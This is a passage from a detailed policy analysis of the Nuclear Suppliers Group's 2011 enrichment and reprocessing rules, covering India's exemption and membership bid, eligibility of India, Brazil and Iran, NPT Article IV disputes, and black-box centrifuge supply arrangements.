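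India had made a series of promises in return. The decision by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) lists them:

- India would separate its civil plants from its military ones and put the civil plants under IAEA safeguards.
- It would sign an Additional Protocol for its civil plants.
- It would follow the NSG's Guidelines and bring its export control lists into line with the group's.
- It would continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.
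- It would not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it, and it would support international efforts to limit its spread.

The exception was narrower than its public reception suggested. It exempted sales to India of items made for nuclear use from three provisions of paragraph 4, provided the items were for civil plants under safeguards. Transfers still had to satisfy "all other provisions" of the Guidelines, and sensitive exports were to "remain subject to paragraphs 6 and 7". In *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee*, India's foreign minister told reporters the same day that his country could now resume "full civil nuclear cooperation" with the world (Mukherjee 2008).

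In 2008, paragraphs 6 and 7 did little to restrict transfers to India, because neither mentioned the NPT. A member could have sold India a reprocessing plant without breaking the letter of either paragraph. Such a sale would not meet the 2011 criteria.

The Hindu (2011) said this tore up a bargain. It argued that the new NPT criterion could only be aimed at India. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were also outside the treaty, but paragraph 4 already prevented nuclear sales to them, so the criterion changed nothing for them. Indian officials had privately complained of a "rollback" when the draft first appeared in November 2008. The newspaper also recalled Prime Minister Manmohan Singh's statement to Parliament in August 2006 that India would place its civil plants under safeguards only after all restrictions had been lifted.

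The newspaper had a good case that the rules were aimed at India. The Arms Control Association's *New Nuclear Suppliers Rules a Net Plus*, which welcomed the rules, called them "country neutral" but added that they closed one of the gaps left by the India exemption. Condoleezza Rice's 2008 promise to Congress also supports the newspaper's reading.

The charge of a broken promise is weaker. The 2008 decision cites a particular edition of the Guidelines for the provisions it sets aside, but for those that still apply it cites the Guidelines "as revised", with no edition number. The natural reading is that later revisions count. The decision also calls for the NSG's chair to consult India about proposed changes, but it gives India no veto. Hibbs adds that India knew at the time that the group planned to tighten paragraphs 6 and 7, and that two senior American officials had told the Senate in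 November 2005 that Washington did not intend to provide India with enrichment or reprocessing technology.

India's practical loss is less clear. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, pointed out that India already had enrichment and reprocessing plants. "It is about prestige," he said in Businessworld's *Nuclear suppliers tighten trade rules*. Prestige was surely a large part of it, but Viski names India as the only country that had clearly said it wanted to import the technology from an NSG member. India had also asked for American help with reprocessing used fuel for a fast-breeder reactor, which runs on plutonium.

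#### What the sellers told India

The three governments with the most to sell tried to reassure India without changing the new rules. On 23 June 2011 the White House (2011) welcomed criteria that would allow transfers only to countries that complied with their non-proliferation obligations. The State Department said the same day that the United States remained committed to full civil nuclear cooperation with India. The two statements are compatible only if "full" cooperation excludes enrichment and reprocessing. American officials had said in 2005 that it did, but India had never accepted this.

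Russia's foreign ministry also declared that the new rules did not affect the 2008 decision, which was accurate because the exemption had never waived paragraphs 6 and 7. Hibbs doubted that Russia would sell India enrichment or reprocessing technology, given its past reluctance to export either. Viski reports that the two countries were still negotiating on the subject in 2012, although Russia had decided in at least one case to build a reprocessing plant at home instead of in India.

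France went furthest when its foreign minister, Alain Juppé, told The Hindu in October 2011 that the new rules would not prevent future exports of the technology to India. Before the rules were final, French officials had made clear that their industry would not transfer it. Juppé was right in that the Guidelines are not legally binding, but a French government that made the sale would have had to disregard a criterion France had agreed to in June 2011. None of the agreements India had signed with France, Russia or the United States included a transfer of either technology.

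#### The membership bid

The White House announced in November 2010 that it intended to support India's full membership of the NSG, according to the Congressional Research Service. At the Noordwijk meeting, the United States began a discussion of what the group should require of a candidate like India, but many governments remained cautious.

Membership would not have given India the right to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology. Hibbs explains that, under the group's practice, a new member has to write the Guidelines into its own law, including the NPT criterion. India would have been helping to administer a rule that excluded it. India stood to gain a say in future changes and a form of recognition as a nuclear-armed state that the NPT cannot give it.

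India formally applied to join the group in May 2016. The group's annual meeting in Seoul the next month ended without a decision. China was the most prominent of the governments that wanted candidates to belong to the NPT. The IAEA's November 2016 circular lists 48 participating governments, including Mexico and Serbia, which had joined since 2011, but not India.

India's bid was still open ten years later. During a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi in June 2026, Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership, according to the India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach*. New Delhi welcomes such statements, but they change little because Slovakia's support cannot outweigh another member's objection.

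### India, Brazil and Iran under the new rules

The table applies paragraph 6 to three countries as of mid-2011, when the rules took effect. Iran had been in dispute with the IAEA since 2002, when its undeclared enrichment work became public. In September 2005 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The Board then referred the case to the Security Council, which ordered Iran to stop enriching.

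| Condition | India | Brazil | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active refusals of dual-use goods by more than one member (calls for extra restraint) | Yes, according to Hibbs | Not public | Probably: a dozen suppliers had refused Iranian requests by 2005 |
| 6(a)(i): NPT party in full compliance | No, not a party | Yes | No, a party but not in compliance |
| 6(a)(ii): no open safeguards case | Yes, though safeguards cover only its civil plants | Yes | No |
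| 6(a)(iii): adheres to the Guidelines and has reported on its export controls | Yes, by its promise of 2008 | Yes, as an NSG member | No, does not adhere |
| 6(a)(iv): agreement with the supplier | Has agreements with three suppliers, none covering such a transfer | Would need one for the sale | Would need one for the sale |
| 6(a)(v): commitment on physical protection | To be made to the supplier | To be made to the supplier | To be made to the supplier |
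| 6(a)(vi): safety standards and conventions | Yes, a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety | Yes, a party to the same convention | Doubtful, not a party to it |
| 6(c): comprehensive safeguards agreement in force | No | Yes, the Quadripartite Agreement | Yes |
| 6(c): Additional Protocol in force | No, signed in 2009 but not yet in force | No, relies on "pending this" | No, signed in 2003 but never in force |
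| Eligible? | No | Yes, if the supplier accepts ABACC for now | No |

India would have failed the criteria even if its additional protocol had been in force. Hibbs notes that the protocol's text may not follow the IAEA's model closely enough to satisfy 6(c), and India's lack of a comprehensive safeguards agreement is a bigger obstacle. To qualify, India would have to put all its nuclear material under inspection and give up its arsenal so that it could join the NPT.

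Iran's government could have removed the obstacles to its eligibility, and its position under the second criterion has changed since 2011. In December 2015, after Iran's nuclear agreement with six world powers, the Board closed its long inquiry into suspected weapons work. A supplier could then have argued that the second criterion no longer ruled Iran out, although closing an inquiry is not quite the same as deciding that there are adequate assurances of peaceful purposes. Iran failed the criterion again in June 2020, when the Board called on it to admit inspectors to two sites, and in June 2025 the Board again found it in non-compliance. Even between 2015 and 2020, a supplier that followed paragraph 6 would have had to refuse a transfer, because Iran had not agreed to adhere to the Guidelines and had no Additional Protocol in force.

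## Supplier discretion and the right to peaceful nuclear technology

A country can meet all six criteria of paragraph 6(a) and still find no supplier willing to sell to it. Turkey held up the new rules until early 2011, mainly over how much freedom suppliers should have to refuse such a country. In debating this, the group also returned to an older argument about whether the NPT entitles its parties to enrichment and reprocessing technology.

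### The factors in the clean text

Under the clean text of November 2008, which McGoldrick prints in full, suppliers were to "exercise vigilance" to ensure that a plant was meant for peaceful purposes. They were also to consider other factors, with three given as examples:

- whether the buyer had a "credible and coherent rationale" for wanting the technology to support a civil nuclear power programme
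- whether the transfer would harm the buyer's own stability and security
- "general conditions of stability and security"

A supplier had to consider these factors but could make the sale whatever it concluded. The United States had wanted the first factor to be mandatory, so that suppliers would have to refuse a buyer without a credible rationale.

That test would have suited the deals of the 1970s, when, in McGoldrick's judgement, none of the five would-be buyers had a commercial reason for wanting their plants. But governments with peaceful intentions have also wanted these plants for reasons other than cheap fuel. McGoldrick's examples include doubts about foreign suppliers, national prestige and the hope of selling enrichment to other countries. The clean text did not settle which of these reasons would count as credible. Canada, for instance, wanted to compete in the international enrichment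 market, but its power reactors run on natural uranium. A strict supplier might have told Canada that its power programme did not need an enrichment plant.

One of the two stability factors concerned the effect of the sale, while the other covered general conditions, so a supplier could cite a war in a country neighboring the buyer even if the sale would not make it worse.

### Who objected, and why

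Turkey feared that suppliers would treat it as part of an unstable region. Viski quotes an American embassy cable in which Turkish officials argued that the group should not "victimize" a country because its neighbours were "problematic". Turkey borders Iran, Iraq and Syria, and it was planning a large nuclear power programme. It was willing to accept the objective criteria because a country could meet them through its own conduct.

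The Netherlands and Canada objected on similar grounds. They called the rationale test a "negative" criterion and held that only bad behaviour should disqualify a country. The Dutch objection is surprising because the Netherlands, one of the three Urenco countries, was a potential seller and would have applied the test itself. McGoldrick attributes the two countries' opposition partly to commercial interests and partly to a genuine concern that suppliers should not deny the technology to states that kept their promises.

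Judging countries only by their conduct is risky because an enrichment plant can run for decades, and a good record is weak evidence of how a future government will behave. Iran was already a party to the NPT when it sought this technology in the mid-1970s, a few years before its revolution, and a supplier that looked only at its conduct would have had no reason to refuse.

South Korea had objected to the earlier American proposal to bar sales of the technology to countries that had promised to do without it. South Korea was researching ways to treat used reactor fuel, had built a laboratory-scale plant for this in 2005, and hoped to become a major nuclear exporter. North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so the proposal would have held South Korea to a 1992 agreement that the North had not kept. It would also have left countries that had made such a promise worse off than those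 that had not, giving other countries little reason to make one.

Viski lists such promises among the factors in the clean text, but the version McGoldrick prints does not mention them.

### What replaced the factors

In the final text, negotiators removed all three examples. Under the new paragraph 6(b), as published by the IAEA, suppliers should consult the buyer to ensure that the technology is for peaceful purposes only. They should also take into account "at their national discretion, any relevant factors as may be applicable". Viski presumes that these factors include the old ones and past promises to forgo the technology. If so, a supplier could still treat the 1992 agreement as a factor against a transfer to South Korea.

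Paragraph 6(b) also refers to two older provisions that give suppliers further grounds for refusal. In paragraph 4(e), suppliers reserve the right to add their own conditions as a matter of national policy. The United States had already set a strict condition of this kind in its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United Arab Emirates, which bars the Emirates from having enrichment or reprocessing plants on its territory.

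The group calls the other provision, paragraph 10, its non-proliferation principle. Under this principle, a supplier should approve a transfer only if it is satisfied that the transfer would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons or to nuclear terrorism, whatever the rest of the Guidelines allow. A supplier with real doubts about a buyer should therefore refuse, even if the buyer meets all six criteria, whereas paragraph 4(e) only permits a supplier to be stricter than the others.

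The supplier must consult the other members under paragraph 6(d) before transfers begin, but it could already have signed a contract and issued a licence by then. Paragraph 6(d) also cites paragraph 16(b), under which governments consult on sensitive cases so that no transfer adds to "risks of conflict or instability". Members could therefore still raise regional stability when they consulted one another, even though Turkey had removed it from paragraph 6(b).

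### Did the change matter?

Hibbs expected the deletion of the subjective criteria to have "no effect in substance". The table compares the two versions.

| Question | Clean text, 2008 | Final text, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| May a supplier refuse a buyer that meets the objective criteria? | Yes | Yes |
| Should it consider whether the buyer has a credible rationale? | Yes | Only if it thinks this relevant |
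| Should it consider stability? | Yes | Only if it thinks this relevant, though members should consult on sensitive cases |
| Should it consult the buyer about peaceful purposes? | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Should it consult other members before transfers begin? | Yes | Yes |

Hibbs is right about a supplier that does not want to sell. Such a supplier could refuse Turkey under the final text for any reason the clean text allowed, and for other reasons too, because "any relevant factors" is broader than a list of examples.

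His argument is weaker for a supplier that does want to sell. The clean text would have required such a government to consider why the buyer wanted the plant and how the sale might affect the buyer's stability. The final text lets it decide that neither question is relevant, which would make it harder for other members to complain that it had not considered them.

Even so, the loss was small. The clean text required suppliers only to consider the factors, and Viski points out that governments face no formal consequences for ignoring the Guidelines. A supplier must also still satisfy itself that the plant is for peaceful purposes, which it can hardly do without asking what the plant is for.

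Turkey gained less than it had asked for. It had opposed any guideline that could be used to deny enrichment and reprocessing technology to a country in good standing, and suppliers could still refuse to transfer it. But Turkey secured a right to be consulted, and the Guidelines no longer suggested that suppliers examine conditions in its region before selling it a plant.

### What "eligible" means

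Paragraph 7, which covers only enrichment, opens with three sentences that were not in the clean text. Under the first, all states that meet the criteria in paragraph 6 "are eligible for transfers" of enrichment plants, equipment and technology. In the second, suppliers recognise that they must apply the paragraph's special arrangements, chiefly the black-box condition, consistently with Article IV of the NPT. Under the third, suppliers "may not abrogate the rights" of states that meet the criteria when applying those arrangements.

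Governments could read this opening in two ways. The Bush administration had argued that the NPT gives no right to enrichment or reprocessing. On that view, suppliers may sell to an eligible country but need not. The Netherlands and South Africa had told the group that all states in good standing were entitled to the benefits of nuclear energy, including enrichment and reprocessing. A government that shares their view could read "eligible" as recognizing that entitlement, and the promise not to abrogate rights as confirming it.

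The rest of the text supports the narrower reading. Paragraph 6(a) lists the conditions a buyer must "at least" meet, paragraph 6(b) leaves other factors to the supplier, and paragraph 10 applies regardless of what the other provisions allow. The promise about rights covers only the special arrangements in paragraph 7, so it does not restrict a supplier's freedom to refuse a sale under paragraph 6. There is no similar promise about reprocessing.

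However, the text does not specify which rights eligible states have. Governments that disagreed about those rights could therefore accept it, but their disagreement about the treaty remained.

### The argument from Article IV

The Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* reproduces the two paragraphs of Article IV. The first protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. They have this right "without discrimination" and in conformity with Articles I and II, which contain the promises not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. In the second, the parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Those able to do so are also to cooperate in developing peaceful uses further, especially in states without nuclear weapons.

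Critics of the suppliers' rules build an argument on this text:

1. The right to peaceful nuclear energy covers the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing.
2. Parties that have the technology must help other parties obtain it.
3. The only condition the treaty places on such transfers is that the IAEA applies safeguards.
4. The NSG has added conditions of its own.
5. Those extra conditions are therefore inconsistent with the treaty.

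The first claim rests on the fact that Article IV makes no exception for enrichment or reprocessing. Iran makes this claim most explicitly. In *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), its Permanent Mission in Vienna claimed an inalienable right to "a full national nuclear fuel cycle". It accused a group of states of trying for decades to "demonise" parts of this right and of artificially linking them to the spread of weapons.

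The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has stressed that the treaty sets no condition on transfers other than safeguards. When the IAEA's Board discussed an international fuel bank in June 2009, as a reserve for countries whose normal supplies fail, the movement rejected any attempt to discourage a peaceful technology because of its "alleged 'sensitivity'". It feared that guaranteed fuel would become a reason to tell countries that they did not need plants of their own. At the NPT review conference in May 2010, according to McGoldrick, it argued that the treaty does not prohibit transfers of sensitive equipment but only requires comprehensive safeguards on them.

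South Africa took this argument into the NSG. McGoldrick reports that in 2008 it was willing to accept the objective criteria, even the Additional Protocol. By 2009 it was insisting that the group require nothing beyond the NPT. McGoldrick finds this surprising for an NSG member, since exporters founded the group because they thought the treaty's conditions were too weak. If South Africa meant that membership of the treaty was enough, Iran would also have been eligible in 2009, when the Security Council was ordering it to stop enriching uranium.

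The critics can also cite the final document of the 2010 review conference, which the suppliers themselves accepted. In it, the parties agreed to respect each country's "fuel cycle choices", to facilitate transfers of nuclear technology, and to eliminate "any undue constraints inconsistent with the Treaty". After this agreement, suppliers can still argue that their own constraints are neither undue nor inconsistent with the treaty, but it is harder for them to argue that decisions about enrichment fall outside Article IV altogether.

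### How suppliers reply

One reply is that the right comes with conditions. Article IV protects peaceful uses in conformity with Articles I and II, so a government that seeks weapons cannot rely on it. This justifies the criteria on compliance with the treaty, and arguably those on safeguards, which provide evidence of compliance. It does less to justify the criterion on the Additional Protocol, which the treaty does not require, or a supplier's refusal of a compliant country because of "relevant factors".

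Another reply is that the NSG does not need authorization under the NPT. Hibbs writes that the group has never drawn its legitimacy from the treaty, because its founders thought that the treaty did not provide enough assurance against the misuse of exports. Even so, all 46 member governments were parties to the NPT in 2011, and an informal agreement among them could not cancel their obligations under it.

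The strongest reply is that a right to develop a technology does not include a right to buy it from a particular seller. The treaty refers to the "fullest possible" exchange, which leaves governments to judge what is possible, and it does not name any item that a party must sell. A country refused an enrichment plant can still try to build its own under safeguards. The Non-Aligned Movement points out that the treaty does not prohibit sensitive transfers, but that does not show that suppliers are obliged to make them.

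The main dispute is over whether a party with the technology must help others obtain it. The Bush administration also rejected the claim that Article IV covers enrichment, but a supplier can accept that claim and still refuse a sale.

Critics have a better case against suppliers acting together than against any one of them. A buyer refused by one government can try another, but if nearly every government with the technology applies the same conditions, the buyer may have no other supplier, and the promise to facilitate exchange does little to help it. The suppliers' best answer is that a willing government can meet most of their conditions. De Klerk made a similar point in his 2011 interview with Arms Control Today, saying that the conditions created clarity for countries that wanted the technology. This answer does not apply to paragraph 6(b), because a buyer cannot prepare for factors that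 each supplier chooses for itself.

### Is the group a cartel?

French diplomats had worried in 1975 that other countries would see the nuclear exporters as a cartel that limited competition among its members, and Hibbs expected Iran to present the 2011 rules as proof that they were one. For nearly a decade, Iran had claimed that it built its own fuel-cycle plants because the Nuclear Suppliers Group systematically denied it technology and fuel. Hibbs reports that Non-Aligned governments at the IAEA sympathized with this claim.

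Iran's complaint has some truth to it. American pressure stopped Russia from supplying Iran with a centrifuge plant in 1995. According to press reports McGoldrick cites, the United States also pressed Russia in 2000 not to sell Iran laser enrichment technology. This helps explain why Iran looked for other sources, but not why it failed to declare its enrichment work to the IAEA, as its safeguards agreement required.

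The commercial part of the charge is also plausible. Companies in a few member states do nearly all the world's commercial enrichment, and every new plant abroad could take business from them. In the letter that accompanied the 2011 text, the governments recognised the need to separate assurances about proliferation from "commercial competition".

The rules may favour established companies by making new competitors less likely, but that is weak evidence that they were meant to protect those companies. Most NSG members had no enrichment or reprocessing plants when they negotiated the rules, so they had no sales to protect, and some wanted to keep the option of buying a plant. Any of these governments could have blocked a text that served only the sellers. The NSG also does not fix prices or divide up customers, and its members' enrichment companies compete with one another.

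Secrecy makes the charge harder to answer. In 1995 the NPT's parties called for transparency in nuclear export controls through dialogue among all interested parties to the treaty. The Zangger Committee, the older group of exporters that interprets the treaty's safeguards requirement, cited this call when it described its work in a paper for the 2026 review conference. De Klerk wanted the NSG to explain itself more to outsiders, but said some members did not want to be specific about the issues under discussion.

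### The dispute at recent NPT meetings

The two sides have kept returning to the subject at preparatory meetings for review conferences. In its 2019 working paper *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy*, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT emphasised "once more" the need for international cooperation on peaceful uses. The group submitted another paper with the same title in April 2025, and Reaching Critical Will's archive of conference documents, *Working papers*, lists a paper by Iran on Article IV for the same meeting.

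Canada and the Netherlands, which had defended the rights of compliant states inside the NSG, belong to the Vienna Group of Ten. Despite its name, the group has eleven members, all of them also in the NSG. Its 2024 paper, *Addressing "Vienna issues"*, dealt with both export controls and cooperation on peaceful uses. Canada and the Netherlands had objected only to export controls that could exclude a country with a good record.

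The 2026 review conference opened in New York on 27 April. States with and without nuclear weapons had been deeply divided over disarmament and peaceful uses, according to Pandey's *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?* (2026). On the first day, the United States led a long objection to Iran's nomination as one of the conference's vice-presidents, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The Non-Aligned Movement had nominated Iran for the largely ceremonial post. Iran's nuclear programme was also among the subjects governments could not agree on for the final document.

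Many states without nuclear weapons see limits on technology as part of a wider imbalance. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, said it was "simply wrong" for nuclear-weapon states to expect others to keep their non-proliferation promises without progress on disarmament, the news agency IPS reported. The NSG's criteria do not address disarmament, but all five nuclear-weapon states belong to the group and helped write them.

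The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third review conference in a row to do so. The 2010 document remains the parties' last agreed statement on the subject. Kiribati told one of the conference's committees that the parties could still build on the 2010 action plan, according to a United Nations transcript. The plan includes the promise to remove "undue constraints" on nuclear transfers, but the parties have never agreed whether the NSG's conditions count as undue constraints.

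## Black-box supply: running an enrichment plant without being able to copy it

Even if a country meets the criteria of paragraph 6 and finds a willing seller, under paragraph 7 the supplier should deliver only an enrichment plant that the buyer can run but not reproduce, and that enriches uranium to no more than 20 per cent uranium-235. This is the "black box" discussed in the negotiations, although the phrase does not appear in the text the IAEA published.

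### The 20 per cent limit

Under paragraph 7(a), suppliers should seek a legally binding undertaking from the buyer's government that nobody will modify or operate the plant to produce uranium enriched above 20 per cent. The undertaking also covers any other plant that contains the supplied equipment or is based on the same technology, so the limit would apply to a copy the government built despite the other restrictions.

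The old paragraph 7 let a buyer enrich uranium above 20 per cent with the supplier's consent, and the 2011 text drops that exception. But the new wording is softer in one respect, because suppliers need only "seek" the buyer's agreement to the limit, whereas under the old text the buyer "should agree" to it. A supplier that sought this agreement, failed to get it and sold the plant anyway could claim to have complied with the new wording.

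The IAEA classes uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as highly enriched. Below that level, a bomb would need an impractically large amount of uranium. A much lower limit would have interfered with civil uses, because many research reactors run on fuel enriched to just under 20 per cent. According to McGoldrick, every US nuclear cooperation agreement except the one with the United Arab Emirates lets the partner enrich American uranium up to 20 per cent. Some congressional staff and outside experts still objected when they heard that Washington was negotiating such terms with Vietnam.

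The limit restricts a plant's output but does little to reduce its capability. Russia had agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme and sell it as reactor fuel. In *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a paper for an international commission on disarmament, Glaser (2009) estimates that this uranium, if mixed with natural uranium, would run 50 large reactors for about ten years. That is about one tonne per reactor per year. By the IAEA's rule of thumb, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium may be enough for a bomb, so a tonne of weapons uranium corresponds to more than 30 bombs.

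A plant that supplies one reactor could not make quite that much weapons material in a year, because diluting highly enriched uranium wastes some of the work that went into enriching it. But making enough for a single weapon would take only a small part of the plant's annual capacity, and an even smaller part of the capacity of a commercial plant serving several reactors.

For this reason, paragraph 7(a) also says that suppliers should seek to design and build the plant to "preclude, to the greatest extent practicable," production of uranium enriched above 20 per cent. It does not specify how. A suitable design can make exceeding the limit slower and more conspicuous, which gives inspectors time to notice and governments time to react. It cannot stop an owner who is willing to rebuild part of the plant, because the same kind of machine can enrich uranium both below and above the limit.

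The promise and the design both depend on inspection. Under paragraph 7(e), the supplier and the buyer should design the plant so that the IAEA can inspect it easily, and they should consult the agency before construction starts. Planning for inspections early is much cheaper than adapting a finished plant.

### What the buyer does not get

Paragraph 7(b) contains the black-box condition. It applies to methods that had already produced enriched uranium on a significant scale by the end of 2008, which in practice means centrifuges. (Newer methods, such as laser enrichment, have separate terms.) Suppliers should do three things:

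- They should avoid, "as far as practicable", transferring the enabling technology, meaning the design and manufacturing knowledge needed to reproduce the equipment.
- They should seek an "appropriate agreement" under which the buyer accepts the equipment or plant on conditions that "do not permit or enable replication".
- They should share what the buyer needs for regulation and for safe installation and operation, but without divulging enabling technology.

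The condition relies on a buyer being able to run a machine without knowing how to make one, as an airline can fly its aircraft for decades without learning to build a jet engine. A contract that forbids copying satisfies the word "permit", but "enable" requires secrecy, because only secrecy can make copying difficult for a buyer that breaks the contract.

The second instruction lists "enabling technologies" among the things a buyer might accept, although suppliers are supposed to avoid transferring them. The negotiators most likely expected some sales to include know-how and wanted conditions on that as well. The clean text of 2008 was a little firmer because it called for conditions that "at a minimum" prevented replication. The final version omits the words "at a minimum".

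The third instruction could cause the most trouble. A nuclear safety regulator needs information about a plant to license it, and may want to know how a machine fails and what happens when it does. But the regulator is part of the buyer's government, and the black box is meant to keep that government from learning how to build the machines. Paragraph 7(b) gives no guidance for cases where the regulator says it needs information that the supplier considers enabling technology.

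### Urenco's plant in New Mexico

Suppliers had been selling enrichment plants on black-box terms for years before 2011. The best-documented case began in April 1990, when Urenco was considering a plant in the United States. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands signed an agreement with the United States to protect any centrifuge information sent there during the early phase of the project, before the four governments had agreed on a plant. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office published the text in *Agreement between the Three Governments of the United Kingdom* (1990).

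The three European governments and the United States signed the agreement on the plant in Washington on 24 July 1992. The European governments agreed to let Urenco's technology into the United States for use by a joint venture between Urenco and American companies. All four governments promised to use the machines, the plant and the uranium it produced only for peaceful purposes. Germany's official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, printed the agreement in the *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994). The agreement took effect on 1 February 1995, and the UK Government (2018) confirmed in a later treaty with the United States that cooperation under it was continuing.

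The agreement defined classified information to include information "incorporated in centrifuge equipment and components". Each machine was therefore classified, just as its drawings were, and only people cleared to read the drawings were cleared to look inside it.

McGoldrick describes the plant Urenco built at Eunice as a black box from which no sensitive technology passed to the United States. By his own account, though, the American regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reviewed the arrangements, and Urenco employees who were American citizens had access to design knowledge. Some Americans therefore learned how the machines worked, but they were bound by security rules that both sides trusted. McGoldrick doubts that the same arrangements would suit every country.

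### Owning half the company without seeing the secrets

France wanted to replace its ageing enrichment plant, which used an older method, gaseous diffusion, with centrifuges. The French nuclear company Areva had no competitive centrifuge of its own, so it turned to Urenco, its main European rival. The two became equal owners of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which develops and manufactures centrifuges. Glaser dates ETC to 2003, and McGoldrick dates the agreement that gave Areva its half to July 2006.

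The governments set the terms in a treaty signed at Cardiff on 12 July 2005, which appears in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2007). ETC makes the centrifuges. Urenco and Areva buy them, run their own plants and compete for customers. Each of the two companies is entitled to as many centrifuges as it certifies it needs, and ETC may not favour one customer over another within the four countries.

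The French company Areva could own half of the manufacturer, ETC, and fill a plant with its machines without learning how to make them. Under the treaty, the four governments must ensure that no shareholder gains access to classified information because it owns shares. Glaser writes that only the Urenco countries had access to the technology itself.

A committee with one representative each from the governments of France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain supervises ETC and decides unanimously. It must approve any transfer of centrifuge technology out of the four countries, any licence ETC grants to use it elsewhere, and ETC's choice of factory sites. Each government can therefore veto ETC's sales to a new country, a power it does not have over other NSG members' exports.

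Areva used ETC's centrifuges in its new French plant, Georges Besse II. The treaty requires the plant to be under IAEA safeguards, and France must ensure that its operator does not produce weapons-grade uranium for use in weapons. Glaser adds that Urenco's older plants in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have also been black boxes in many respects since ETC took over centrifuge manufacturing. On this account, even the companies that know the technology best now separate plant operation from centrifuge manufacturing in their own countries.

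### Clearances, regulators and worn-out machines

Areva also planned a plant in Idaho called Eagle Rock, again with machines from ETC, but never built it. On 24 February 2011, four months before the NSG agreed its new rules, the United States and the four European governments signed an agreement in Paris to cover Eagle Rock and any other new American plant that used the technology. The text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2012), shows in unusual detail how governments protect the technology in a black-box plant.

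Unless the governments agree otherwise, classified information from Europe goes first to the NRC, which must protect it at least as strictly as the Europeans do. It travels by diplomatic bag, approved encryption or another agreed secure method. Anyone who wants to see it needs a clearance from their own government and approval from either the NRC or the joint European security agency. The European governments must give American regulators what they need to protect the information under American law, but the US government may not use it for other purposes, including commercial ones, without the European governments' written consent. If either side loses classified information covered by the agreement, it must normally tell the other without delay.

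The technology may leave the United States only to return to the countries it came from. For example, the operator can send machines that arrived from France back to France, but cannot sell them to a third country.

The agreement also restricts what the Europeans can learn from the American plant. US law classes some data about enrichment as "Restricted Data", even when the machines that generate them are foreign. ETC, Urenco and Areva needed a way to see how their own machines were performing, so the governments agreed on a procedure:

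1. The companies write a guide to the data they expect the plant to generate, based on their experience elsewhere, and the US government reviews it.
2. A reviewer, who must be an American citizen, compares data from the plant with the guide before they go to European staff.
3. If the data match, the Europeans may have them, because they contain nothing new.
4. If the data do not match, the US government consults the Europeans and may withhold anything that proves to be new.
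5. The NRC audits samples of the data, usually once a year.

The governments thought the plant was very unlikely to generate anything new, but the procedure still restricts the supplier as well as the buyer. The European companies keep the manufacturing secrets, and the United States can withhold unexpected operating data.

The agreement runs for 30 years and then renews for 15 years at a time. If it ends, the obligations on peaceful use, inspection, physical protection and secrecy continue for as long as the technology or equipment remains under American control, unless all five governments agree that the hardware is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity. The agreement's articles do not oblige the operator to destroy or return old machines.

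This omission hardly matters in the United States, but stored retired machines would be an obvious place to start for a government that wanted to learn how to build centrifuges. Paragraph 7(b) does not mention retired machines either, so a careful supplier would have to cover them in the "appropriate agreement" it seeks from the buyer.

### Recipients that already had the bomb

The other precedent is Russia, which has exported small centrifuge plants to China since the 1990s, according to Glaser. McGoldrick confirms that it did so on black-box terms. China has since developed its own centrifuges, but this alone does not show that it copied the Russian ones.

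| Plant | Maker of the machines | Owner of the plant | IAEA inspection, as of about 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eunice, New Mexico | ETC | Urenco | Offered to the IAEA |
| Georges Besse II, France | ETC | Areva | Required by the Cardiff treaty |
| Eagle Rock, Idaho (never built) | ETC | Areva | To be offered to the IAEA |
| Shaanxi, China | Russia | Chinese state industry | Yes |
| Lanzhou, China | Russia | Chinese state industry | Offered, but the IAEA had not taken it up |

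The United States, France and China are nuclear-weapon states, and paragraph 1 exempts sales to such states from all the Guidelines except the controls on retransfer. These sales therefore would not have needed to meet the black-box condition even if it had existed at the time.

The suppliers had other reasons for secrecy. Centrifuge designs are worth a lot of money, and a treaty between the British, German and Dutch governments had governed how they handled the technology since 1970. The suppliers also wanted to keep the designs from reaching others through a customer. Glaser observes that the sales took place between countries that "trusted" each other, and that proliferation concerns "mattered little".

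The precedents show that a customer can buy a large plant, license it and run it commercially without being told how to make the machines. But they do not show that black-box supply would stop a government determined to copy the machines, because none of these customers needed a purchased centrifuge to make a bomb. All three already knew how to enrich uranium by other means, and an American company was working on its own centrifuge plant in Ohio.

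They are also poor precedents for paragraph 7(a). The articles of the Paris agreement limit the plants to peaceful uses but do not cap enrichment at 20 per cent. The equivalent promise in the Cardiff treaty concerns weapons-grade uranium made for weapons.

Inspections should be stricter for a sale under paragraph 7 than for earlier sales. Glaser expected the IAEA to inspect very few of the new plants in nuclear-weapon states because it was short of money. Those states also do not have to send the agency a plant's design information until the agency selects the plant for inspection, while a non-nuclear-weapon state must send it when it is still considering construction. Inspectors would therefore be involved from the start with a buyer under the 2011 rules.

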